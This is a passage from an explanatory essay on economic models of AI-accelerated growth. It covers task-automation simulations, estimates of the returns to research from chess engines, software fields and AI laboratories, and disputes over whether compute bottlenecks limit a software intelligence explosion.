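| The human share approaches zero but never reaches it | stays near 36% | rises slowly towards 19% | infinite income around 2060 |
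| Machines do every task after some date | rises to 100% | infinite income at a finite date | infinite income around 2060 |

If historical trends continue, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. The three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years because none of them comes close to automating its last tasks before then. Data from the next few decades therefore couldn't show which ending is right.

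If all machines improve like computers, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Reserving 3% of tasks for people reverses the result. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may go on doing for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. For a model of scientific knowledge, it matters more whether research includes any such task. The simulations can't isolate this effect because they use one list of tasks for both goods and research. If people always had to care for the sick but machines could do all of science, knowledge might grow hyperbolically while total output stayed limited.

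Charles Jones presented newer simulations in May 2026. If historical patterns continue, income in 2060 is 15% above the old trend. In the faster case, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% in 2040 instead of just under 10%. He describes both cases as an explosion that could happen, "but slowly".

### How close the slow case is to exploding

In the middle version, where the human share of tasks approaches zero, Jones and Tonetti derive a single number that decides whether growth explodes:

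Φ = r · [e_N + e_M · s/(1 − s)]

The returns to research, r, show how much a 1% rise in research spending eventually adds to the stock of ideas. The exponents e_M and e_N show how much a 1% rise in ideas then adds to the productivity of machines and people at a given task. The long-run capital share s determines how much better machines matter, and dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra output that people reinvest in more machines. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one. If it is below 1, income per person settles at a growth rate of

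Φ · n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth.

For private business, e_M is 4.13, e_N is 0.5 and s is about 0.36, so Φ is about 0.95. With 1% population growth, long-run growth is 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to approach that rate. For the computer calibration, e_M is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06, well above the threshold of 1.

A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 for the difference to mean much. The long-run growth rate is 9% at Φ = 0.90 and 32% at Φ = 0.97. Jones and Tonetti's earlier draft, from January 2026, put Φ above 1, with growth reaching at least 5% a year in every scenario.

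The values printed in March are not quite consistent either. In the model, s equals 1/(μ · (1 − σ)), where μ measures how steeply machines' advantage over people declines towards the last tasks. With the stated μ of 3.46 and σ of 0.3, s is 0.41 rather than the printed 0.36, which σ = 0.2 would give. An s of 0.41 would raise Φ to about 1.14 and make the slow case explosive as well.

Charles Jones may since have moved to the lower value, σ = 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes an essay Jones published in the summer. In that essay, machines replace all cognitive labour, which counts as 50% of inputs, and output rises by 19%. The static formula for infinitely productive machines gives 19% at σ = 0.2 but 35% at σ = 0.3.

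These changes affect the slow start less than the long-run result. Income in 2060 is 19% above trend in the January draft, 13% in the March draft and 15% in the May draft. An economy near the line accelerates so gradually that which side it is on makes little difference for forty years.

Bottlenecks also delay the explosion in the fast case. A single equation with the same Φ and initial growth of 4.2% a year, but without the tasks, reaches infinity after 23 years, while the full model takes about 40. Jones and Tonetti call the single equation only a rough guide, but the comparison suggests complementary tasks delay the explosion by about 17 years but don't prevent it.

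### Disputes over the tasks and the automation rate

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Charles Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. They disagree almost entirely about the model's inputs rather than its structure. The blogger expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks the model would produce similarly fast growth if it included them.

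The main criticism concerns the use of past automation rates. For most of the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, engineers built a separate machine or program for each task, so the last tasks understandably took a long time. AI systems that apply what they learn on one task to others might take over many of the remaining tasks together. Bayesian Investor dates the shift to such systems to about a decade ago and notes that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of its effect. The evidence offered for a break from past rates is METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has risen rapidly.

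At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19% in 2023 to about 14% in 2040. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would fall to about 9%. Bayesian Investor expects it to be close to zero, at least for tasks that growth requires. These projections differ by much more than any plausible error in the historical record, so better historical data would do little to resolve the disagreement.

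The METR evidence concerns cognitive work, and the blogger's extension of it to physical work is a prediction. Charles Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, because the US defence agency DARPA held its robot car race in 2005, more than twenty years ago. But self-driving cars fit the older pattern of building a system for one task, so they are weaker evidence about systems that learn many tasks.

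The fixed task list is also open to dispute. Everyday experience suggests that technology creates new tasks, such as repairing computers. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, firms invent new tasks for people as machines take over old ones. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out on theoretical grounds, because when every task is essential, adding one gives production another weak link and can reduce output. They instead treat new methods as better ways of doing permanent tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and found that it was more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

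This simplification is reasonable for farming but less convincing for research, where a new field can require work that nobody did in 1950, such as training a neural network. New tasks could speed up growth or slow it. For example, if abundant AI research created a need for people to check the results, the human share of tasks would shrink more slowly than the model assumes.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. That holds if machines are then the only input. But the blogger expects other limits after 2030, such as energy, and the elasticity would still determine how strongly an energy shortage held back output. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI can't create more of.

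*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) responds to the January draft, mainly by objecting that its model leaves out directed research. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in the same proportion. But firms would have strong incentives to direct research at the tasks that hold everything else back, because automating those tasks would be worth the most. This could shorten the long tail of hard-to-automate tasks. However, firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the estimated rate of 1.7% already reflects some directed research. The objection matters most if AI makes research easier to direct.

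Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also leaves out a separate loop in which AI research improves AI. It gives all research a return of one third, while Davidson and colleagues use 1 for software and 5 for computer hardware. This choice, rather than bottlenecks, may explain much of the difference between a slow acceleration and an explosion within decades. Coey suggests tracking several kinds of ideas and questions whether λ and φ would stay constant, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work.

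Another proposal is to add "digital workers", with their own investment and their own productivity at each task. This would let AI labour multiply much faster than ordinary machines. This faster growth alone would not remove the bottleneck, because digital workers that couldn't do the last tasks would only add to the supply of work that was already abundant. They would mainly help by taking over tasks sooner.

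Coey's last objection is that better computers in the model raise productivity only at tasks that machines take over completely, not at the tasks people still do. Many people now use AI for part of a task and do the rest themselves. If this became common, their productivity at those tasks would grow faster than the assumed 0.5% a year. In the version where people always do 3% of tasks, that rate also sets long-run growth, so raising it from 0.5% to 3% a year would raise long-run growth to 3% a year.

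Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them into a model. None of these proposals comes with a forecast, so they show where the simulations might be too slow but not by how much.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate, and a disclaimer in their January draft calls this the key "weak link" in the results. A language model may give a sensible estimate of how much of car painting was automated in 1957, but its estimates over time may also show a smooth trend where the history was uneven. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a bias that affected every answer.

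The March version tests how much such a bias could matter. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, baseline growth rises from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, and the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Almost all past productivity growth would then come from people and general improvements. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula for Φ in terms of the data:

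Φ ≈ [growth of human productivity + x/(1 − σ)]/growth of total output

If human productivity grows at 0.5%, total output grows at 3% and σ = 0.3, halving x from 1.7% to 0.85% lowers Φ from about 0.98 to 0.57. Long-run growth in income per person is then 1.3% a year and does not accelerate.

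## Estimating how fast discovery gets harder

Forecasts of automated research depend heavily on the returns to research, r, which economists estimate by comparing records of past research effort with records of progress. Finding records that measure the right things is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### From a historical record to a number

The first step is to choose a measure of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually use total factor productivity. They can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. An error in measuring output, labour or capital therefore affects the result. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China, where one study found productivity growth of 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004 and another found almost none. The two studies used different estimates of China's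 output in 1978.

Economists next measure research effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. Most records give only spending, which also goes up when researchers are paid more. Suppose spending grows by 7% a year and wages by 4%. Effort then grows by about 3% a year. If technology grows by 1.5% a year, r is 0.5. Without the wage adjustment, the estimate would be 0.21.

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* To calculate the "effective number of researchers" in the United States, they divided investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of people the money could have hired. They treat a graduate in 1949 as equivalent to one in 2015, although Ekerdt and Wu's findings suggest that the average researcher has become less able.

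The last step is to fit the research equation. For steady growth, it gives

r = λ/β = (growth of technology)/(growth of effort)

From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27.

Steady growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so this calculation can't estimate the two separately. The table gives three pairs of values that fit these average growth rates equally well.

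| λ | β | Growth just after a tenfold rise in effort | Time for half of a small deviation in growth to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 14.1% | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 4.5% | 27 years |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.8% | 135 years |

Telling these pairs apart requires a period when effort moved away from its trend, and the US data contain very little such movement. Erdil and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.974 between effort and productivity, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β.

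The last column also shows when the simple division is unreliable. The division assumes that growth has already settled at its long-run rate, and settling takes a long time if λ is small.

### The economy, computer chips and crops

Bloom and colleagues use a slightly different method, which doesn't require steady growth. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. With λ = 1, the research equation implies that research productivity equals c · A^(−β), so β is the rate at which it falls divided by the rate at which technology grows.

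| Measure of technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | Yearly growth of technology | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 5.1% | 1.6% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Transistors on a chip | 6.8% | 35% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US farm productivity | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 9.9% | 1.4% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, also counting crop protection | 6.2% | 1.4% | 4.5 | 0.22 |

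Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but β is much lower for chips because the number of transistors grew so quickly. After each doubling of technology, maintaining the same growth rate takes 1.15 times as much effort for chips (β = 0.2) and 8.6 times as much for the whole economy (β = 3.1).

The two corn estimates use the same yield data. Research on seeds alone grew faster than research on seeds and crop protection together, so the narrower measure gives a higher β. Yield data alone can't show which measure is right.

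The chip estimate also depends on counting transistors. If useful computing power rose only with the square root of the number of transistors, r would be 2.5 instead of 5. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, explosive growth would then require more automation.

Bloom and colleagues wanted more cases but often couldn't match research effort to the progress it produced. The price of artificial light, for example, has an excellent long record, but it fell because of research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes, and nobody knew how to add up all that research. The published cases therefore have unusually clear boundaries and may not be typical of research.

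### Whether effort explains US productivity

Dividing one growth rate by another gives a value for r even if the two series are unrelated. To test for a connection, Erdil and colleagues added random variation to the research equation and estimated the parameter values that made the actual US data most likely. Their best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51.

This estimate is too imprecise to show that research effort had any effect. If effort had no effect, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the record, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. Across the other 94, r has a median of 0.25 and a standard error of only 0.06.

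Assuming that research raises productivity, the ratio is therefore fairly well known, but the US data only weakly support that assumption. The weak support reflects the smoothness of national data more than it suggests that research does nothing. Any two series that rise steadily for decades will be correlated, so it is hard to tell whether research drives growth or merely rises alongside it.

### Chess engines

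Chess software provides a better test because its developers measure progress often. Stockfish is a leading open-source chess program whose volunteers propose changes and test them on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They measured technology by converting each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it. A rise of 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of computing time.

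The record has 255 observations between 2013 and 2023, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. Such a jump would be almost impossible under ordinary random variation, so the fitted equation allows for occasional large leaps. It gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. Testing activity and chess strength don't follow the same smooth trend, so this record allows separate estimates of the two exponents.

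Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by growth in the number of tests of 23% a year gives an r of 2.4, which overstates the long-run return because it includes part of the rapid early progress. At the fitted values, efficiency growth had not yet settled to its long-run rate. Tests growing by 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and half of any deviation from that rate takes almost eight years to fade.

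The link between effort and progress is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the record and tested it on the rest. A version that included effort assigned the remaining 20% a likelihood about 16 times as high as a version without it, which is modest support for including effort. However, volunteers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress partly causes effort.

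The number of tests depends on computers as well as people, so an r of 0.83 measures the return to thinking and equipment together. The return to thinking would be lower if the supply of computers stayed fixed.

### Other software

For most software fields, the only available figure for progress is an average over several years. Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method for four such fields. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 38, and narrowed it using the average rate of progress and the number of people publishing in the field. The table's growth rates for the number of authors are derived from their figures.

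| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Yearly growth of authors | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. Logic solvers check whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within given limits.)

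All four medians are above 1, the level at which fully automated software research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. But each estimate is based on a single observation of progress, which can't show whether the equation fits the field. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data for them are particularly rough. Their two-year doubling time combines the usual doubling time for chips with a remark that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

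Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article to the survey by Erdil and colleagues, gives the most weight to chess because the chess data are the best. It also notes that the threshold of 1 is exact only when technology means how efficiently a trained AI system runs. The vision data measure how efficiently developers can train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. A gain in either doesn't translate directly into more AI researchers.

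### AI laboratories

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). When they counted papers in the field, the central estimate of r and its entire 90% interval were above 1. Their second measure used the staff and computing power of one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025.

The second estimate uses continuous growth rates, in which a rate of 1.1 means roughly a tripling each year:

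- Algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1, or 3 times a year.
- Computing power grew at 1.3, or 3.7 times a year.
- Staff numbers grew at 0.85, or 2.3 times a year.

To combine compute and staff, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. Allowing for shares given to staff and for other research costs, they arrive at about 75%, and they use the midpoint of 67%. These figures give

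r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Two reasonable measures of effort in the same field therefore put r on opposite sides of 1. Raising the compute share from 59% to 75% lowers r only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.93. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, ranging from a halving of the required compute every eight months to a fourfold gain each year. With the same inputs, these give an r between 0.9 and 1.2.

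These values assume that thinking and compute grow together. If the stock of chips stays fixed, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by only 0.33% under a Cobb-Douglas function. The relevant return then falls to about 0.32, and the same correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. If thinking and compute are complements, the loop is even weaker.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) interprets the evidence more favourably and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The correction for compute explains much of the disagreement. The correction matters less for explosive growth in the wider economy, where hardware and production also contribute. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, lowering the software weight from 1 to 0.32 raises the required automated share only from 13.3% to 14.6%.

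### Research from other fields

An AI company also benefits from research it doesn't pay for. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network, and this idea draws heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language-model papers omits that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff also omits researchers at universities.

The omission biases the estimate of r downward if the missing effort grew more slowly than the measured effort, which Ho and Whitfill think is likely for academic research. For example, if universities supply half of the useful research and their effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.4, compared with about 1.15 at the company, then total effort grows at about 0.78 and the estimate of r rises from 0.96 to 1.4.

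But this higher return applies only if universities expand too. If a company automates its own research while outside research stays constant, a 1% rise in its effort raises total effort by 0.5%, and its own return is 0.7. Correcting for spillovers can therefore raise the return for the field while lowering it for any one company.

Deciding whose work counts as research effort is especially hard in a new field. For computer chess, one could count the people working on the best few programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. The first group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group lowers the estimate of r. Critics of Bloom and colleagues have objected that the result for chips changes under reasonable alternative measures of effort. Erdil and colleagues think their own weak result for US productivity strengthens this criticism.

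### Gains that depend on scale or data

Some software gains get larger as computers get faster. Suppose a new method needs n · log₂(n) steps to solve a problem of size n, where the old one needed n². At a size of 1,000 it is about 100 times as efficient, and at a size of one million it is about 50,000 times as efficient. Measured efficiency would keep rising as people moved to larger problems, even if nobody improved the method further.

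If AI software has progressed partly in this way, some of the gains attributed to researchers came from growth in compute. Those gains would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, so the measured r would be too high for a software-only loop. Epoch AI makes a similar point about discovery itself, noting that hardware and software have improved at similar rates in the past, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex algorithms.

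Better training data could distort the estimate in the same way. A model trained on cleaner or more useful examples needs less compute to reach a given level of performance, so its developers appear to have found a better algorithm. But the equation has no separate input for data, and counts of staff and chips leave out much of the cost of producing it. Ho and Whitfill suggest controlled experiments to measure how much of the progress comes from data. If the share is large, they would be less confident in a software explosion, though AI systems might also learn to filter and write training data.

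Measuring technology by intelligence instead of efficiency would change the estimate again. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. But smarter researchers might contribute far more than a larger number of ordinary ones, which would raise r.

### Whether research productivity has really fallen

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, also find rising research effort and flat growth in confidential Census records, with research spending about three times as high as in the late 1970s. But they dispute that rising difficulty explains this pattern. Inferring a high β from flat growth requires assuming that growth in ideas translates one-for-one into growth in output, and regulation, weaker competition or a changing climate could also have held output back.

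Fort and colleagues therefore examine two links separately, using patents to measure ideas. The first link is from research to patents. Between 1977 and 2017, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose for US firms as a whole but fell for publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies relied on. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% at the end.

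The second link runs from patents to growth. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth that neither patents nor the firm's own characteristics could explain did decline, particularly after 2002.

This is good evidence that firms have not become worse at producing patents, but weaker evidence against a positive β, because patents per researcher can rise while the growth rate per researcher falls. Suppose that A is the stock of patents, λ = 1 and β = 0.5. For the stock to grow by 3% a year, research effort has to grow by 1.5%. Yearly patents then also grow by 3%, so patents per unit of effort rise by 1.5% a year. Yet if effort stopped growing, the growth rate of the stock would still fall towards zero. When A counts patents, rising patents per researcher imply only that β is below 1.

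Even the US estimate of 3.1 can be consistent with that. If a 1% larger stock of patents raises productivity by p%, the β measured with patents is p times the β measured with productivity. At p = 0.2, a β of 3.1 measured with productivity is 0.62 when measured with patents. The findings of Bloom and colleagues and of Fort and colleagues can both hold if p is below about 0.32.

The choice between patents and productivity may also explain why estimates of β differ across the wider literature. Neves and Sequeira pooled many studies in 2018 and, according to Erdil and colleagues, found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. That suggests a β not far above zero, whereas a β of 3.1 implies steeply diminishing returns. Many studies in this literature count patents, which would give a lower β.

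In a second meta-analysis, on λ, the same pair found in 2020 that adding research effort at any one time has fairly strong diminishing returns. Fort and colleagues also report patent elasticities well below 1, but these are not estimates of λ for the economy because they leave out both duplication between firms and the help firms get from one another's ideas. Fort and colleagues say their estimates are not causal.

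They also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer. One possible explanation they give for the weaker growth after 2002 is that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, research would have become less productive for the economy as a whole, even though each firm's own research worked as well as before.

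Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents another challenge, from a study of US manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. The productivity gain from extra research rose sharply, but the benefits of past research became obsolete faster.

Faster obsolescence can look like rising difficulty. Suppose research effort quadruples over 40 years while technology grows by a steady 2% a year. Bloom and colleagues' method gives a β of 1.7. But if the yearly loss to obsolescence rose from 2% to 6% over the same period, growth before these losses must have risen from 4% to 8% a year. Calculated from growth before losses, β is only 0.9.

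This correction is probably too large for a whole economy. When a rival brings out a better product, a firm's earlier research may become worthless to the firm, but society hasn't lost any knowledge. Faster obsolescence is therefore a better explanation for why companies must keep spending to stay ahead than for why total productivity has grown so slowly.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. If so, an r of about 0.3 partly measures how well companies turn discoveries into products that people buy. AI researchers could then advance knowledge faster than the US estimate implies, while productivity rose much less.

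## Estimating whether thinking can replace equipment

How much automated thinking can speed up research with a fixed stock of equipment depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment. Forecasters often borrow a value from studies of manufacturing, or from Ahmadpoor and Jones's work on teams, which compares people only with other people. A few economists have tried to measure σ for researchers and their equipment, and they disagree about whether it is above or below 1.

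### Inferring σ from spending

Economists usually estimate σ from how buyers respond to prices. When equipment gets cheaper relative to researchers' time, a laboratory buys more equipment per researcher. If the two are substitutes, the laboratory buys so much more that equipment takes a larger share of the budget. If they are complements, the extra purchases don't make up for the lower price, and equipment's share falls.

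Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on salaries and $50 million on compute, and the price of compute then halves while wages stay the same. If the laboratory always chooses the cheapest way to do its research, compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ, and the ratio of compute spending to salaries goes from 1 to 2^(σ−1).

| σ | Rise in compute per researcher | Compute spending relative to salaries | Compute's share of the budget |
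|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 | 67% |

An economist infers σ from the last column. If compute later takes 60% of the budget, the spending ratio has risen from 1 to 1.5, so σ is 1 + ln(1.5)/ln(2), or about 1.6.

This inference assumes that only the price changed. Suppose researchers also became 4.5 times as productive relative to a unit of compute. The same 60% share would then imply a σ of 0.5, because the laboratory would be buying compute to keep its more productive researchers supplied. Prices and spending alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

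### Four AI laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In logarithms, the rule for the cheapest mix of inputs is a straight line with slope σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is their average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within companies over time.

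The companies publish few of these figures. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data firm PitchBook, wages from company accounts, job postings and salary websites, and compute prices from cloud rental rates. They estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The estimated σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased their compute per employee more than proportionally.

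Whitfill and Wu then measured research tools by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, instead of by raw compute. They did this because, as a company's largest models grow, experiments may also have to grow to be informative about them. Dividing research compute by training compute gives the number of experiments, and using this measure gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

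Both estimates use the same spending data, in which compute's share rises. The price of a unit of compute fell, so the rising share suggests substitutes, but the price of a frontier experiment rose, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so by that measure the rising share suggests complements. If the largest model at the laboratory in the earlier example had come to need six times as much compute, each experiment would have become three times as expensive, and the 60% share would imply a σ of 0.6 instead of 1.6.

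| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates depend far more on the choice of column than on the choice of sample. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all these checks qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the others in its column are above 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

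A deeper problem with the frontier estimate is that it assumes research compute is always a third of training compute, which means the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the fitted equation, so its close fit is little evidence in its favour. The data can still show whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when staff became relatively expensive, and apparently they did not. This could mean that staff and experiments are complements, or only that companies racing one another hire everyone they can.

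Whitfill and Wu nevertheless preferred the frontier version when they first posted the analysis online. They argued that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ about the same, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. They also noted a gap in this argument, since adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong. The later paper doesn't choose between the two versions.

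### Objections and replies

One reader of the online version objected that the paper's figures put OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that an error of this kind doesn't affect σ if it is unrelated to prices, since it only shifts the constant. But if the understatement grew as compute got cheaper, the true σ for raw compute is higher than 2.58.

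Another reader doubted that AI companies minimize costs as the method requires. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, a cost-minimizing company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. Whitfill and Wu replied that, by OpenAI's figures for 2024, spending on salaries was only 0.7 times spending on research compute. They accepted that the simple model may be wrong, because hiring quickly is expensive and large buyers of chips may get discounts. If these hiring costs or discounts changed over the decade, they would bias the estimate of σ.

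The most important exchange concerned the argument, which Forethought also makes, that better algorithms make both AI researchers and experiments more efficient. Whitfill and Wu agreed, and worked out that if researchers and experiments are complements, the efficiency that improves more slowly determines the pace of progress. If the returns to research are high enough for both kinds of efficiency, growth explodes whatever the value of σ.

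This doesn't carry over directly to frontier experiments. Companies normally use better algorithms to train more capable models, so the frontier moves as fast as their experiments improve. A company could avoid this by holding its models' capability fixed for a while and training them with less and less compute.

Better algorithms also affect the estimate for raw compute, because they lower its effective price below its rental price. The check that gives 0.89 appears to correct for this lower price. But an algorithm that halves the effective price of compute also doubles its effective quantity, so spending doesn't change. In the earlier example, if algorithms doubled the value of each unit of compute, its effective price would fall to a quarter of its starting level, and σ would be 1 + ln(1.5)/ln(4), or about 1.3. Correcting only the price would give about 0.8. A full correction should therefore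 bring σ closer to 1, but it can't take σ below 1 if compute's share of spending rises as its price falls.

Whitfill and Wu also agreed that they treat all staff as equally able. No company could hire people who think ten times as fast as today's best researchers, so past budgets contain no evidence on whether faster or more able researchers could replace compute where more researchers can't.

### Whether experiments must grow with models

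The choice between 2.58 and −0.10 depends on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. Some evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One entry introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers later used in the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An idea tested in under an hour on eight chips can therefore improve a frontier system.

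The record doesn't show how many other ideas failed at larger scale. Most of the speedup also came from techniques developed outside the contest. Techniques that contestants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques they adapted multiplied the speed by another 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest multiplied it by only 1.6.

Evidence also suggests that small experiments miss important gains. METR cites work by Gundlach and co-authors, who found that the largest efficiency improvements came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the same researchers estimated algorithmic progress at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. A single small experiment would undervalue an innovation that works better at scale, although a series of experiments at increasing sizes might reveal the trend.

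Probably only some experiments have to grow with the frontier. If so, neither of Whitfill and Wu's measures is right, and the true σ could be anywhere between their two estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. METR (2026) adds in a July note that the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments, or in any other input, is not overwhelming.

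### American research since 1968

National data cover a longer period. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ for the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications as the measure of research output. They fitted two equations together, one for output and one for how spending divides between capital and labour. The result depends on how they allow the productivity of each input to change over time:

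| Assumption about productivity | σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs improve at steady rates | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Only labour improves, at a rate that can speed up or slow down | 2.53 | 0.92 |
| Both improve, at rates that can speed up or slow down | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Labour improves steadily; capital follows a wave | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| The same, with capital's weight also estimated | 0.76 | 0.06 |

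Growiec and colleagues prefer the last two rows, which fit the data much better than the others, and conclude that σ is between 0.7 and 0.8. The standard error is only 0.02, but that figure depends on the wave being correct. A wave is flexible enough to absorb movements in output that have some other cause. Its timing is at least plausible, since the productivity of research capital rose from the 1980s to the 2000s, when laboratories were adopting computers.

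They propose that research productivity has fallen because research capital has become scarce, rather than because ideas have become harder to find. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labour by only 2.1%. But in the fitted model, labour also became 1.1% more productive each year, while capital's productivity fell by an average of 1.3–1.6%, so effective labour grew by about 3.2% a year and effective capital by only about 2%. The scarcity therefore depends on the estimated productivity trends as much as on the recorded quantities.

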